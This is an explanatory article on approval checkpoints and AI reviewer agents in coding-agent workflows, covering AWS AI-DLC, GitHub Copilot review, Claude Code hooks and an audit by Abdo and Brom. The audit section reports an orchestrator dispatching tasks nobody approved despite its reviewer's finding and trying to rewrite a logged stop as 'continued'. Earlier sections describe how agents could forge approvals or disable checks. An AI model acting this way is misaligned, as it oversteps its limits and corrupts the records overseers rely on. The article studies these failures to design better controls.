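# Human approval checkpoints and AI reviewer agents in automated software development

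## What approval checkpoints and reviewer agents do in a software workflow

An approval checkpoint, which many companies call a gate, is a point in a software project where work stops until a named person approves a specific artefact, such as a requirements document, a design or a set of code changes. A reviewer agent is an AI system that examines another system's work and reports findings or a verdict, usually without being able to edit that work. Software teams use both to keep control of coding agents, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that read files, edit code and run commands to complete software tasks. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

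Programmers reviewed each other's code long before coding agents existed, but agents have increased the amount of code that someone has to check. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that people cannot read code as fast as agents write it, so human review becomes either a bottleneck or a formality. He proposes letting agents approve routine changes and keeping human approval for high-risk ones. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and many teams would reject its proposal. But the backlog of unreviewed code is a real problem, and it is one reason teams hand part of the checking to AI.

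### One feature, from request to merge

In an invented example, an online shop emails a reset link to customers who forget their password, and the link never expires. Someone asks for links that expire after thirty minutes.

A person or an agent first writes down the requirements: the link stops working thirty minutes after the shop sends it, and a customer who clicks an old link sees a page that offers a new one. The design then specifies where the shop stores the time it sent the link and which part of the program compares that time with the clock. A coding agent then edits the code and writes automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. One test might request a link, move the clock forward thirty-one minutes and check that the shop refuses the link. The agent bundles its edits into a pull request, a set of proposed code changes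 to be reviewed before someone merges them into the shared code.

The orchestrator determines which of these steps runs next. It can be an ordinary program with a fixed sequence of steps, or a language model working from a written description of the sequence. Unlike an ordinary program, a model can generate a justification for skipping a step and then skip it.

Even a feature this small can be misunderstood. If the requirements don't specify when the thirty minutes begin, the agent might count from when the customer opens the email, and tests written by the same agent will probably confirm its guess. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents. One developer described this same problem, in which the agent fills gaps in the plan by guessing and the developer sees the guesses only when reviewing the result.

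### Approving an action, a phase or a merge

Teams differ in how much work one approval covers. At the smallest scale, a person approves each action. Claude Code can ask permission before it runs a command or edits a file, so the user can stop a command that would delete the customer database. But approving individual actions does very little to establish whether the expiry rule is right, and answering the prompts is tedious. Anthropic therefore lets users install a small script that answers for them, and warns them to keep its scope narrow, since a script with no filter would approve every file write and every command. A script can also approve each plan that the agent presents before it starts coding. The transcript then notes that a script gave the permission, because readers could otherwise easily mistake the approval for a person's decision.

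With approval by phase, a person accepts the requirements before design begins and the design before coding begins. AI-DLC, a workflow from Amazon Web Services, asks for a person's approval at every stage. The idea goes back to IBM in 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described formal inspections after the design and again after the code first compiled cleanly. Each checkpoint had exit criteria (defined conditions for passing it), and programmers had to correct all known errors before claiming to have met it. Fagan argued that rework in the early stages was 10 to 100 times less expensive than rework in the last half of the process. That ratio comes from people writing large IBM systems by hand, and an agent that can rewrite a module in minutes may well shrink it, but a wrong requirement still spoils the design, code and tests that depend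 on it.

Many teams require approval only for the final merge. This interrupts the agent least and lets the reviewer see the whole change together with its test results. But the feature is already finished by then, which gives the reviewer a strong incentive to approve it. In the shop's pull request, the reviewer would also have to work back from the code to the question of when the thirty minutes should begin.

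### Commenting, rewriting and halting

Reviewer agents can have quite different powers, and Copilot shows most of the range. Copilot is the AI assistant of GitHub, a platform where teams store code and discuss pull requests. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer only comments by default. It labels each comment high, medium or low in severity, but a "high" label does not by itself block a merge, and the review does not count toward the approvals a project requires.

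The comments often include replacement code that a developer can accept with a couple of clicks, and a "Fix with Copilot" button passes the finding to a coding agent, which makes the change. A reviewer that rewrites code becomes one of its authors, and someone needs to check the new version too. Fagan separated reviewing from fixing. Inspectors recorded errors without looking for solutions, and the designer or programmer made the corrections afterwards, because he thought a team worked best with one objective at a time.

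A reviewer can halt work if it can issue a blocking finding, which somebody must resolve before the work continues. The AI reviewers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, can block a merge this way. The power to approve is separate. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. If a team requires only one approval and turns the feature on, a change can reach the shared code without any person having approved it. Copilot cannot block a merge by withholding its approval, however, because a colleague can approve the change instead.

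### A record that can stop the work

A blocking finding stops the work only if the workflow checks for it before starting the next step. The workflow checks its recorded state, which is a stored record of the stage, verdicts and approvals. For the shop's feature, this record needs at least four fields: the current stage, a fingerprint of the artefact, the reviewer's verdict and the human approval. A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different string.

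The next stage starts only if no blocking finding is open and the approval's fingerprint matches the artefact's current one. In the table below, the stage is always "design", the fingerprints are shortened to four characters, and Dana is the required approver.

| Event | Fingerprint of the design | Reviewer's verdict | Human approval | May coding start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes a first design | a41f | None yet | None | No |
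| The reviewer objects that the design relies on the clock in the customer's browser, which the customer can change | a41f | One blocking finding open | None | No |
| The agent moves the check to the shop's server and the reviewer reads the design again | 7c9e | No blocking finding, for 7c9e | None | No |
| Dana approves the design | 7c9e | No blocking finding, for 7c9e | Dana, for 7c9e | Yes |
| Before coding starts, the agent changes thirty minutes to one day | e210 | No blocking finding, for 7c9e | Dana, for 7c9e | No |

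The last row is why the approval record needs a fingerprint. If the record said only "design approved by Dana", coding would start on a version Dana never saw. The verdict needs a fingerprint too, since a clean review of the old design is no evidence about the new one. The software also has to recompute the artefact's fingerprint each time it applies the rule. Otherwise, an agent can edit the design, leave the stored fingerprint unchanged, and pass.

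GitHub similarly ties approval to a version. When someone adds new commits (saved sets of changes) to a pull request, Copilot's earlier approval lapses, as a human reviewer's does. Copilot reviews the new version only if somebody requests it or the team has configured automatic re-reviews.

A rule this strict also voids Dana's approval when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the design. If she has to approve ten trivial edits in a row, she may stop reading them. Fagan used a threshold instead. When programmers had reworked more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspected all of it again; below that, the moderator who ran the inspection could check the corrections alone. The change from thirty minutes to one day would fall far below five percent of any design document, so a threshold like this is safe only if somebody still looks at the small changes.

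All of this depends on who may write each field. The orchestrator should fill in the stage, and a program should compute the fingerprint. Only the reviewer should be able to enter a verdict, and only Dana should be able to enter an approval, through her own login. If the record is a text file in the project folder and the coding agent can edit files there, the agent can enter Dana's name itself. It might do this without bad intent if it has a vague instruction to complete the record and carry on.

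In accounting, separation of duties means that the employee who requests a payment should not be the one who approves it. GitHub extends this principle to agents. When a project requires approvals, the developer who gave Copilot a task cannot supply one for the resulting pull request, so another reviewer has to approve it.

Authors, whether human or agent, can also influence a verdict without access to the field that holds it. Copilot's reviewer reads a project's custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a convenience because a team can try out new instructions before merging them. But it also lets an author alter the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that the reviewer will judge.

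### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

The shop could write "do not start coding until Dana has approved the design" in the agent's instructions. This is an instruction-enforced control, a rule that holds only if the model follows its prompt. A tool-enforced control is a rule enforced by software that the model cannot skip or edit. The shop could instead use a script that compares the fingerprints before every code edit and refuses the edit if they differ.

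Claude Code calls such scripts hooks and runs them at fixed points, such as before the agent edits a file. If the script ends with exit code 2, the edit is blocked and the agent receives the reason. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, where they found one developer's comparison of hooks with written guidance. In that developer's experience, written guidance gets "quietly deprioritised once context fills up" (context is the text a model can process at one time), while a hook runs whether or not the model treats it as relevant. This is one person's account, without a failure rate.

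Hooks also have gaps, which Anthropic's documentation describes. If a hook's script crashes with an error code other than the one that blocks the action, the action usually goes ahead unless the team has configured the hook to block on failure. A hook that runs only on the editing tools doesn't catch changes the agent makes through shell commands. A project's settings file can switch off a user's hooks, but not those an organisation manages centrally. So a hook is a tool-enforced control in the strict sense only where the agent cannot change the files that configure it.

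A hook can also send a question to a language model and block the action if the answer is no. Software then enforces the block, but the decision depends on the model's judgement. Even if the enforcement is reliable, the hook may stop the work for the wrong reasons or fail to stop it when it should.

### Planner, executor and reviewer

Researchers who build multi-agent systems for software have largely converged on a structure in which a planner breaks the task down, an executor carries it out, a reviewer checks the result, and an orchestrator manages the flow between them. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found this structure to be the most common in a review of 92 studies, selected from about 1,600 records in four research databases. The reviewer relies on test results or compiler error messages, which the paper calls executable feedback, and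 the executor uses them to try again.

Only 13 of the 92 studies were done in industry. Five of those dealt with testing and quality assurance, one with design and none with requirements. The count probably understates what companies do, because the review left out company reports and blog posts, where industrial practice often appears first. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to agents spreading furthest where a machine can check the output, which is a sensible explanation. A test can show that the shop's link still works after thirty-one minutes, but no test can show that the shop wanted thirty, so an AI reviewer of the requirements has to rely on its own judgement.

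One question to ask of any real workflow is whether work actually stops when a blocking finding is open or the approval was given for an older version. That depends on the record, who can write to it, and the software that enforces the halt.

The other question is how capable the reviewer must be compared with the author model, the model that produced the work. Two useful measures are the catch rate (the share of faulty work that a reviewer stops) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound work that it stops). Fagan wanted his moderator to be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project, but not necessarily a technical expert on the program under inspection. But his moderator had the designer, the programmer and a tester in the same room, while an AI reviewer may work alone. Monperrus, though confident in agents, concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the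 author may share its blind spots.

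## AWS's AI-DLC: a person approves every stage

AI-DLC (AI-Driven Development Life Cycle) is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) workflow in which a person approves almost every stage of a project before the next one starts. AWS Labs, which publishes AWS's open-source projects, has released two main versions. Version 1 relied on an instruction to the model to pause for approval. In version 2, scripts keep the record and select the next stage.

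### Version 1: typing "Continue"

When AWS announced version 1 in November 2025, it criticized workflows that force every project through the same steps, stages whose depth can't be adjusted, and tools that automate too much. Its alternative was a folder of plain-text rules. A team copies the folder into its project, and the coding agent reads the main file at the start and the detailed files when it reaches the stages they cover.

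AWS's *Building with AI-DLC using Amazon Q Developer* walks through one small project, a web version of the puzzle in which a farmer ferries a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river. Under a rule against making assumptions for the user, the agent wrote a file of multiple-choice questions about which puzzle to build, how players would control it and whether to save scores. The user filled in the answers and typed "Done". The agent checked the answers for gaps and contradictions, wrote a requirements document and stopped until the user typed "Continue". The user typed it again after the overall plan, after the plan for the code, and after the code itself, which was a single web page.

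The agent also recommended skipping several stages because the puzzle was simple, and the user agreed. This was reasonable for a puzzle, but skipping a stage also skips its approval, so the model influenced how often a person would check its work.

AWS wrote these rules because language models tend to make assumptions and rush to a result, but a rule against rushing is itself an instruction that the model has to follow. Version 1 kept a progress file and an audit file, but it had no scripts to maintain them, so the model filled in both. If the model had skipped a pause, the only evidence would have been entries it wrote itself. *AI-DLC Workflows v2 Has Been Released as a Preview* (2026), from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, includes a table that lists version 1 as having no state management and no audit. That is harsh, since both files existed, but fair given how little they could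 prove. The audit in the next section shows how such instructions fail in practice.

### Version 2: scripts keep the state

AWS Labs released a preview of version 2 in June 2026 and the finished version about five weeks later. An AWS solutions architect had explained the reasoning in a May talk to a Japanese user group. According to Kanamori (2026), in *AI-DLC Workflows 2.0 のご紹介* ("An introduction to AI-DLC Workflows 2.0"), the first version left people with a lot of judging and checking, and the second should reduce this by teaching the machine how people decide. AWS therefore wanted to require fewer human decisions, but it also made each remaining decision harder to fake. These two aims conflict in parts of the design.

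Version 2.4 has 32 stages in five phases: initialization, ideation, inception (requirements and design), construction and operation. According to *The method, the mind, and the machine*, a guide on an AWS staff website, a script called the engine chooses the next stage, not the model, and a second script is the only one that may write the state file.

### One design stage, step by step

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example uses AI-DLC for its expiring reset link, and Dana has just approved the requirements, user stories and mock-ups. The model running the session, which AI-DLC calls the conductor, requests its next step from the engine. The engine reads the state file and a fixed map of the stages, then returns exactly one directive, in this case to run the application design stage. Other directives are to open a checkpoint, run a named tool or stop. The conductor carries out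 the directive and requests the next one.

Each stage has a lead agent, in this case the architect. In most stages the lead agent is a role the conductor takes on, not a separate AI. The conductor loads the architect's written persona and reference material and continues in the same session. It reads the approved documents and produces the design, with short notes on the main decisions and the reasons for them. For the shop, one note might explain why the server, not the browser, checks the time.

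When the conductor saves the design, a hook starts the automatic checks. These check whether the design has the required sections and covers the documents it builds on. For code, they also check for style and type errors. They would catch a missing section on data storage, but not a design that counts the thirty minutes from when the customer opens the email.

A reviewer agent then challenges the design. AI-DLC has two agents that only review. The architecture reviewer covers designs, the division of the project into units, and code, while the product lead reviews requirements, stories and mock-ups from the customer's point of view. According to *Process*, a companion page to the guide, only eight of the 32 stages have one of these reviewers. The stages for security requirements and infrastructure have supporting specialist agents but no review-only agent.

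Since version 2.4, reviewers have instructions to try to refute the artefact, and they must base their findings on evidence a machine can check, such as a test, a validation tool or an acceptance criterion. This rule should reduce vague complaints, but it may also discourage the most useful objection to the shop's feature, that nobody specified when the thirty minutes begin, because no tool can check that. During construction, a hook also stops reviewers from reading neighbouring units' files. That keeps each review focused, but reviewers may miss conflicts between units.

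Finally, the engine opens the checkpoint. The conductor shows Dana the options and waits for her to approve the design or ask for a revision. If she approves, the conductor calls the state script to record the transition. The engine then moves on to the next stage, where the architect divides the feature into units of work.

### What the presence check proves

Each time someone submits a message, a hook stamps that turn as human. When the conductor asks the state script to record Dana's approval, the script checks for a stamp made since the checkpoint opened and refuses if there isn't one. This prevents the model from approving its own design while Dana is away.

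Unlike many hooks, the check also prevents approval if it crashes, because it leaves no stamp and approval requires one. Hooks do fail in practice. On a fresh installation, Classmethod got an error from the hook that starts each session because the program that runs AI-DLC's scripts was missing from the computer. Claude Code classed the error as non-blocking.

The presence check does not prevent rubber-stamping, although *The method, the mind, and the machine* claims it does. Dana can type "approve" without opening the design. The check requires only that a human turn took place, so if she types a question and the conductor mistakes it for consent, the check still passes. It also doesn't identify her, so a colleague at her keyboard would pass too. A setting intended only for tests switches the check off. This setting is an environment variable, which an agent with command-line access can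 often set for itself, so a team would be wise to guard it.

The rule about the state file has a similar weakness, because the file is ordinary text in the project folder. None of the hooks the guide describes would stop an agent from editing it directly, or from writing the shop's code before Dana has approved the design. The only hook that alters the flow of work runs when the model tries to end its turn, to keep the workflow from silently stalling. Another limits what reviewers can read, and the rest record events or run checks afterwards. The scripts can refuse to advance the official record, but an agent could ignore them and still do the work. A team that wants to prevent this would need to add its own hook or permission rule to block code edits until the design is approved.

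The team does get a good record. Every change of state adds an event to an append-only log, where new entries go at the end and older ones stay unchanged. Version 2.0.0 had 67 types of event and version 2.5.5 had 74, according to Classmethod's *Tried running the newly GA'd AI-DLC Workflows v2.5.5 with Kiro CLI* (2026). Someone who reads the log can reconstruct a whole run, including any code that appeared before its design was approved. If the log sits in the same folder as the agent's work, though, only the script's behavior makes it append-only, and the agent could still change older entries. A team worried about tampering can copy the log somewhere the agent can't write.

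### Stages without an approval

The three initialization stages proceed automatically, without a person's approval. They create a folder, identify the type of project and set up the state file, so there is little in them to approve.

Skipping stages matters more. AI-DLC gives each type of project a scope, which marks every stage as "execute" or "skip". A full new product goes through all 32 stages, while a bug fix in one file goes through seven. If those seven include the three initialization stages, which always run, Dana has at most four stages to approve. An agent called the composer can also draw up a plan for a particular task, which a person then approves. That approval deserves more attention than most because the plan determines how many other approvals there will be.

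The biggest exception is construction, where the workflow builds the feature one unit at a time. The first unit is a "walking skeleton", a thin version of the product that works end to end, and it always has a checkpoint. After that, a person chooses once whether to keep a checkpoint for every unit or let the workflow continue autonomously.

If Dana chooses autonomy, several agents can build units in parallel, each in its own working copy of the code. A script called the referee then merges a batch only if its checks pass and it shows no sign of tampering. The scripts also reject any command that would change the plan, because no person is there to approve a new plan. AWS Labs' *AI-DLC Workflow v2.7.0* describes a later release that extends autonomous construction to separate copies of the whole repository.

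These limits are sensible, and the order helps because a person has approved the design and seen one working unit before the agents continue on their own. But if the design starts the thirty minutes at the wrong moment, the agents' own tests will probably repeat the mistake, and the referee will merge the result. The earlier approvals therefore matter more when the agents work autonomously, and people give those approvals by reading documents.

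### The reviewer advises and the person decides

A reviewer's verdict doesn't appear to block the checkpoint. The clearest description is Classmethod's list for version 2.0.2, which labels the reviewer "LLM advisory", alongside the automatic checks and the human approval. Version 2.4 fits that description. Its state script can approve, reject or skip a stage, or change the scope, and the guide ties each of these actions to a human presence. The script has no transition for a reviewer's objection. The reviewer doesn't write to the state file either, because only the script may do that, though a hook logs that a delegated agent ran.

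So if the architecture reviewer finds that the shop's design relies on the clock in the customer's browser, Dana can approve the design anyway. This keeps responsibility with somebody who can answer for it, and a false alarm takes her a few minutes to read and doesn't hold up the project. But it depends on her reading the finding and understanding why it matters, and in autonomous construction she may not see it at all. The code-generation stage has a reviewer, but the referee decides what to merge based on the checks, so a concern that no check covers could easily get lost.

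The review may also not happen. AWS Labs recommends Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model from Anthropic, for running AI-DLC in Kiro, AWS's own coding tool. In instructions quoted by Classmethod, it warns that with weaker models the conductor may skip the reviewer pass or "rush approval gates". The warning dates from version 2.0, when the engine already chose the stages, but the steps within each stage, including the review, still depended on the model following instructions.

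Version 2.7 addresses a different problem, stale reviews. According to AWS Labs, the workflow now binds each review to the exact artefact and source state the reviewer inspected. Anyone who writes a custom stage with a reviewer must also name the artefact under review. The release notes do not give the binding mechanism, but a fingerprint of the kind described earlier would work.

Binding the review to the "source state" as well as the design makes it possible to detect changes that a fingerprint of the design alone would miss. Suppose the reviewer accepts the shop's design because the existing code already stores the time of every email, and a colleague then removes that part of the code. The design hasn't changed, but the review no longer holds. The binding doesn't oblige Dana to act on a finding, and the notes don't include a similar guarantee that her own approval lapses when the design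 changes.

### Cheaper models for the reviewers

In version 2.4, AI-DLC assigns nine of its 14 agents to Opus, Anthropic's stronger line of models, and five to the cheaper Sonnet. The nine include the architect, the developer and the quality agent that leads testing. The five are the two review-only agents and three agents that plan deliveries, releases and operations.

The real division is probably sharper than nine to five. Most stages run inside the conductor's session, so they use the session's model, Opus by default, whichever agent leads them. An agent's own model setting applies mainly when the conductor hands work to a separate agent, as it does for a review. So Opus usually writes the design and Sonnet tries to refute it.

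An earlier version of AI-DLC assigned models using a setting name that Claude Code silently ignored, so the assignments never took effect. Anyone comparing reviews from before and after the fix may unknowingly be comparing different models.

Cost seems to be the main reason for the policy. *The method, the mind, and the machine* describes design and building as the heavier work, groups review with coordination, and presents the choice of model as a cost that each team controls. It doesn't argue that a cheaper model is good enough to find faults in a stronger model's work. Its advice for saving money is to "keep reviewers strong" and put the supporting agents on cheaper models, but the default settings give reviewers weaker models.

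The default was much the same in July 2026. Classmethod reports that version 2.5.5 in Kiro's command-line tool defaults to Opus 4.8 for the conductor and Sonnet 4.5 for the agents it delegates to. Classmethod changed these settings and ran its own trial on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AWS Labs lists no change of policy in the notes for version 2.7.

A team can close the gap between author and reviewer by moving the reviewers up to Opus, which costs more, or by moving the session down to Sonnet. The architect inherits the session's model, so the second option moves it down to the reviewers' level. That option is cheap, but it weakens the author, and AWS Labs warns that it also makes the conductor more likely to skip the review.

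### Results outside AWS

There is very little independent evidence that AI-DLC's checkpoints and reviewers improve software. Classmethod's two trials are useful on installation and settings, but neither reached a review. In the first, the firm installed version 2 in three coding tools, ran the built-in health check and started a project. In the second, it asked for a simple calculator and chose the prototype scope, which includes eight of the 32 stages. That trial ended after the workflow produced three questions about the calculator's purpose, functions and users. Classmethod sells Anthropic's products and AWS consulting, so it isn't fully independent, though it openly reports the problems it had.

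Engineers at Wantedly (2026), a Japanese recruitment platform, describe using the workflow in their own team. They already wrote up each piece of work as an issue, with its specification and design decisions, before coding. Version 1 then took them through requirements and approvals that they had in effect already completed, so they added their own workflow to the agent's instructions and stated that it could skip stages. They found version 2 more predictable but had trouble choosing the right scope. Their account covers one team and gives no count of faults caught or missed, but it does show that people may look for a way around a checkpoint that repeats a decision they have already made.

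Classmethod's *I Attended the 1st Study Session of JAWS-UG AI-DLC Branch* mentions companies besides Wantedly that gave first-hand accounts of adopting the method early. Adoption doesn't show whether the approvals and reviews work. To find out, someone would have to run the same projects with and without these checks, plant faults, and count how many faults reach the finished code.

### Other places to put the approval

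Other workflows ask for approval less often. Kiro has a planning mode that produces requirements, a design and a list of tasks, and the developer reviews each before the agent continues. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, has separate commands for the specification, the technical plan, the task list and the code. The developer continues by typing the next command, so in its basic form the command also serves as approval, much like "Continue" in the first version of AI-DLC. Both tools pause while a misunderstanding is still easy to correct, and three or four approvals are easier to take seriously than twenty-nine. The AI-SDLC approach goes further and leaves agents autonomous within each phase. That suits phases whose output a test can check, but it suits a requirements phase less well because nobody sees a wrong guess until the phase is over.

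## An audit of a workflow whose checks were instructions to the AI

The first version of AWS's AI-DLC relied on instructions, and AWS later moved its record of stages and approvals into scripts. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examines a workflow that kept almost every control as an instruction, using logs of how the model handled those instructions. Abdo and Brom, of the Federal Institute of Brasília, designed the workflow for Claude Code and used it on nine features in seven projects in September and October 2026. Four features were software, including a numerical solver in Fortran. The other five produced technical books, material for a research article, and the paper itself. The agents finished 288 of 581 planned tasks and completed five of the nine features.

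### Six stages and a rule for stopping

In the first stage, the agent interviews the user, one question at a time, and writes a decision record containing a single decision and the alternatives the user rejected. The second stage produces a specification, in which the agent must back every technical claim with a source it has opened. The third produces a plan that lists the files the work will affect and gives each step its own test. The fourth splits the plan into tasks that an agent could carry out without knowing anything else about the project. The fifth is execution, and the last is archiving, in which the agent stores the feature's documents and proposes lessons for later features.

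After each of the first four stages, the user reads the document and approves it in words. The agent then changes the document's status field, and the next stage may start only if that field shows the approval. The agent could change the field without approval, because only its instructions forbid it.

A reviewer agent checks each document before the user sees it. The orchestrator, the main Claude Code agent, should send the reviewer only the document's location and stage. The reviewer works from a closed list of defects for that stage, such as an acceptance criterion that depends on taste or a test that nobody can run as written. Claude Code restricts the reviewer to read-only tools, so it can't rewrite what it reviews. According to Abdo and Brom, this restriction is the only control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

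The reviewer rates each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The orchestrator must fix the blocking findings itself and pass the others to the user, and it must not ask for a second review. The model that wrote the document therefore also decides when a blocking finding has been fixed, and the finding doesn't halt anything by itself.

During execution, the orchestrator gives each task to a new executor agent, with a list of the files the task may change. Before each round, it records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's deliverable folder, and it does so again after every block of tasks. If any file has changed without being declared in a completed task, the orchestrator must record the change and stop the round.

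By design, this check ignores changes outside the deliverable folder and any later changes in the same round to a file that a task has already declared. The more serious weakness is that the orchestrator makes the inventory, compares the files, writes the verdict and then has to stop itself. The rule is also conditional (stop *if* something undeclared has changed), which may make it harder to follow. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, the model behind nearly all of the recorded work in the audit, and found that it complied with 78.0 percent of directly worded policies but only 64.2 percent of conditional ones.

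### Eleven flagged checks and four stops

The logs contain 247 of these checks. The orchestrator flagged 11, and the check stopped the round in four of them.

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| The program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, at the authors' request or with their authorisation | 3 | 0 |
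| A test command that rebuilt files its task had not listed | 1 | 0 |
| The executor | 1 | 1 |

Most of these changes were harmless or wanted. The sync program left temporary files, reset the modification times of two scripts and restored an older version of a build product, a file that the project's own software can regenerate. In the three orchestrator cases, the authors had asked for or authorised the change during a round, although one log entry cites no request. The workflow had no procedure for accepting new requests mid-round, so the orchestrator acted on them directly and the changes counted as undeclared. The executor's only flagged change was a set of cache files left by a syntax check that nobody had requested.

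A strict stop would therefore have interrupted Abdo and Brom mostly for false alarms. In the project that produced their paper, the check stopped a round because the sync program had changed two timestamps, and the authors told the agent to resume and stop asking at each step. When the check stopped a later round, the work resumed under that standing instruction. Abdo and Brom suggest comparing file contents instead of timestamps and declaring programs such as the sync client in advance. That would remove many of the false alarms, though they haven't tested it. Ignoring the sync program entirely would be risky, since in one project it sent a whole folder of the deliverable to the trash.

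The orchestrator restored that folder and then made a new inventory as its baseline, so later checks compared against the state after the episode. It made new baselines after undeclared changes on at least two other occasions. The audit also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. In one project, for example, it had regenerated parts of a data pipeline outside any task. The true number of checks with undeclared changes is therefore higher than the 11 that the orchestrator flagged.

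The executors kept to their file lists fairly well but broke other rules. In one feature, an executor refactored code without being asked and deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation.

### What the reviewer found

Of 20 documents with surviving review reports, 15 had at least one blocking finding at the first review, including every specification and every task list. The most common blocking defect was an unproven technical claim in a specification, followed by subjective acceptance criteria and tests that nobody could run as written. If these findings are correct, they are useful to have before coding starts.

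Across 111 reports, the AI reviewer produced 508 findings, but nobody checked whether they were correct. It declared a document free of defects only five times, although it had been instructed to expect that result most of the time. The first drafts may have been poor, or a model given a list of defects and a document to compare with it may nearly always find something. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, so it gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate.

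The orchestrator also called the reviewer far more often than the workflow allowed. In the three projects whose main transcripts survive at least partly, 51 calls were repeat reviews, and they used about three quarters of the reviewer's tokens (the units of text that determine what a model costs to run). Thirty of them followed a report that had no blocking findings. Six of those thirty reported a blocking finding, so the repeats weren't all wasted. The earlier reviews may not have missed anything, though, because the document had been revised in between.

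In 39 of 81 recorded prompts, the orchestrator gave the reviewer more than the document's location and stage, such as summaries of earlier findings or claims that it had fixed them. A separate reviewer is supposed to judge the document without the author's account of it, which is the idea behind the experiments on fresh-session review. Telling the reviewer that a problem is fixed gives it a reason to check that problem less carefully. A short program could build the prompt from the location and stage alone, so that the orchestrator couldn't add anything.

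### Four tasks that nobody had approved

The most instructive failure happened during the revision of a technical book. The orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which doesn't clearly answer the question. The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a task list the authors had already approved.

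The orchestrator then asked the reviewer to audit the new tasks. The reviewer correctly reported that nobody had approved them and that one would require the executor to make a decision itself. Within two minutes the orchestrator had changed the wording and sent the tasks to executors, without requesting another review or asking the authors.

The authors objected to the replacement and ordered the orchestrator to reverse it. When it did, the block check flagged the reversal. The check had not flagged the unapproved replacement, presumably because the four new tasks declared the files they would change. The orchestrator could write to the list that its own changes had to match.

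The orchestrator logged a stop for the reversal. Seconds later it ran a script to rewrite that verdict as "yes, continued", but the script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived. Four minutes after that, with no message from the authors, the orchestrator was checking the next block in the same round. A reversal ordered by the authors arguably needed no stop, but if the script had worked, the log would have shown a clean check, and the authors would have had much more trouble reconstructing what happened.

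A more capable reviewer would not have helped. The reviewer ran on Claude Opus 5, as did the orchestrator except for a handful of responses from the newer Opus 5.5. The reviewer identified the fault and reported it before any figure had changed, but it had no authority to halt the work, and the tasks could be dispatched regardless of its report.

The reviewer rated the finding serious, though arguably it should have rated it blocking. The serious rating would have been enough if the orchestrator had followed the workflow's rules, which send serious findings to the user. A blocking rating would have sent the finding back to the orchestrator to fix, and the orchestrator might well have counted the edits it made to the tasks before dispatching them as the fix. A program that compared the task list's fingerprint with the approved one would have prevented any dispatch, whatever rating the reviewer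 chose.

A missing approval is easy to spot because the reviewer only needs to compare two documents, so the case doesn't show that a reviewer of equal capability would find a subtle error in the Fortran solver. Capability was also not the problem in a smaller episode from the same book. In four separate tasks, executors noted that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures. Each time, the orchestrator copied the note into the log, but nobody acted on it until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

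### How far to trust the audit

Abdo and Brom had no control condition of comparable features run without the checks, so the lists and inventories may not have contributed to the executors' good record on file lists. They also designed the workflow, were its only users, and studied their own work. They disclose this, and their findings are unflattering to the design, which makes it less likely that they tilted the results in its favor.

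The larger problem is that Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself, including coding where each flagged change came from, and no second human coder checked the result. Separate agent sessions reviewed the manuscript and found unsupported claims, including the authors' first reading of the figure case, which they then corrected. Outsiders can't recompute the individual checks because the orchestrator saved inventories only for whole rounds. The figure case is better supported than most of the counts because the authors read it in the log, the transcript and the project's version history.

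### Three modes of enforcement

Abdo and Brom describe their workflow using terms from *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026). Hartman, who works at the data company Databricks, sorts frameworks for coding agents by what the agent can ignore.

The first of Hartman's three modes is persuasion, in which every rule is text that the model can ignore. His example is superpowers, an open-source set of instructions that tells agents in the strongest terms to write tests before code. In the second mode, front-loaded structure, a team puts its effort into the specification and plan and then largely trusts the agent to build what they describe. He places GitHub's Spec Kit in this mode. The third mode consists of controls the agent cannot edit, and Hartman built his own framework, Consort, around it.

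In Consort, an ordinary program decides which step runs next. People approve the plan, the specification and its list of tests, each finished piece of work, and the release. Once people approve the specification and test list, the program stores a fingerprint of them and checks later versions against it. The tests are locked while the agent works on the code. The program records success only when the tests pass against a temporary copy of the real database, regardless of what the agent reports.

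These categories describe individual controls better than whole products. Abdo and Brom's workflow relies on persuasion, except for the reviewer's read-only tools. AI-DLC's scripted state belongs to the third mode, but its reviews depend on the model following instructions. Hartman had to revise his comparison while writing it because BMAD, a rival framework, added gates enforced by code and a program to run its steps.

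Hartman shows analytically that an agent can't skip Consort's controls. He says this doesn't prove the resulting code is better, which he leaves as a hypothesis for a future experiment, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest in testing his own framework. As in AI-DLC, a person can still approve a document without reading it. Consort also needs a database and a lot of machinery, which Hartman thinks a throwaway prototype doesn't justify.

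### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, ran the same job fourteen times, translating parts of a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. Eleven of the runs used a loop in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. In eight of those, the team's own orchestrator, CodeScribe, enforced limits in code by capping the number of iterations (calls to the model) in each pass, rejecting forbidden commands and blocking edits to protected files. The other three used Claude Code with the same kind of loop and the limits written in the prompt.

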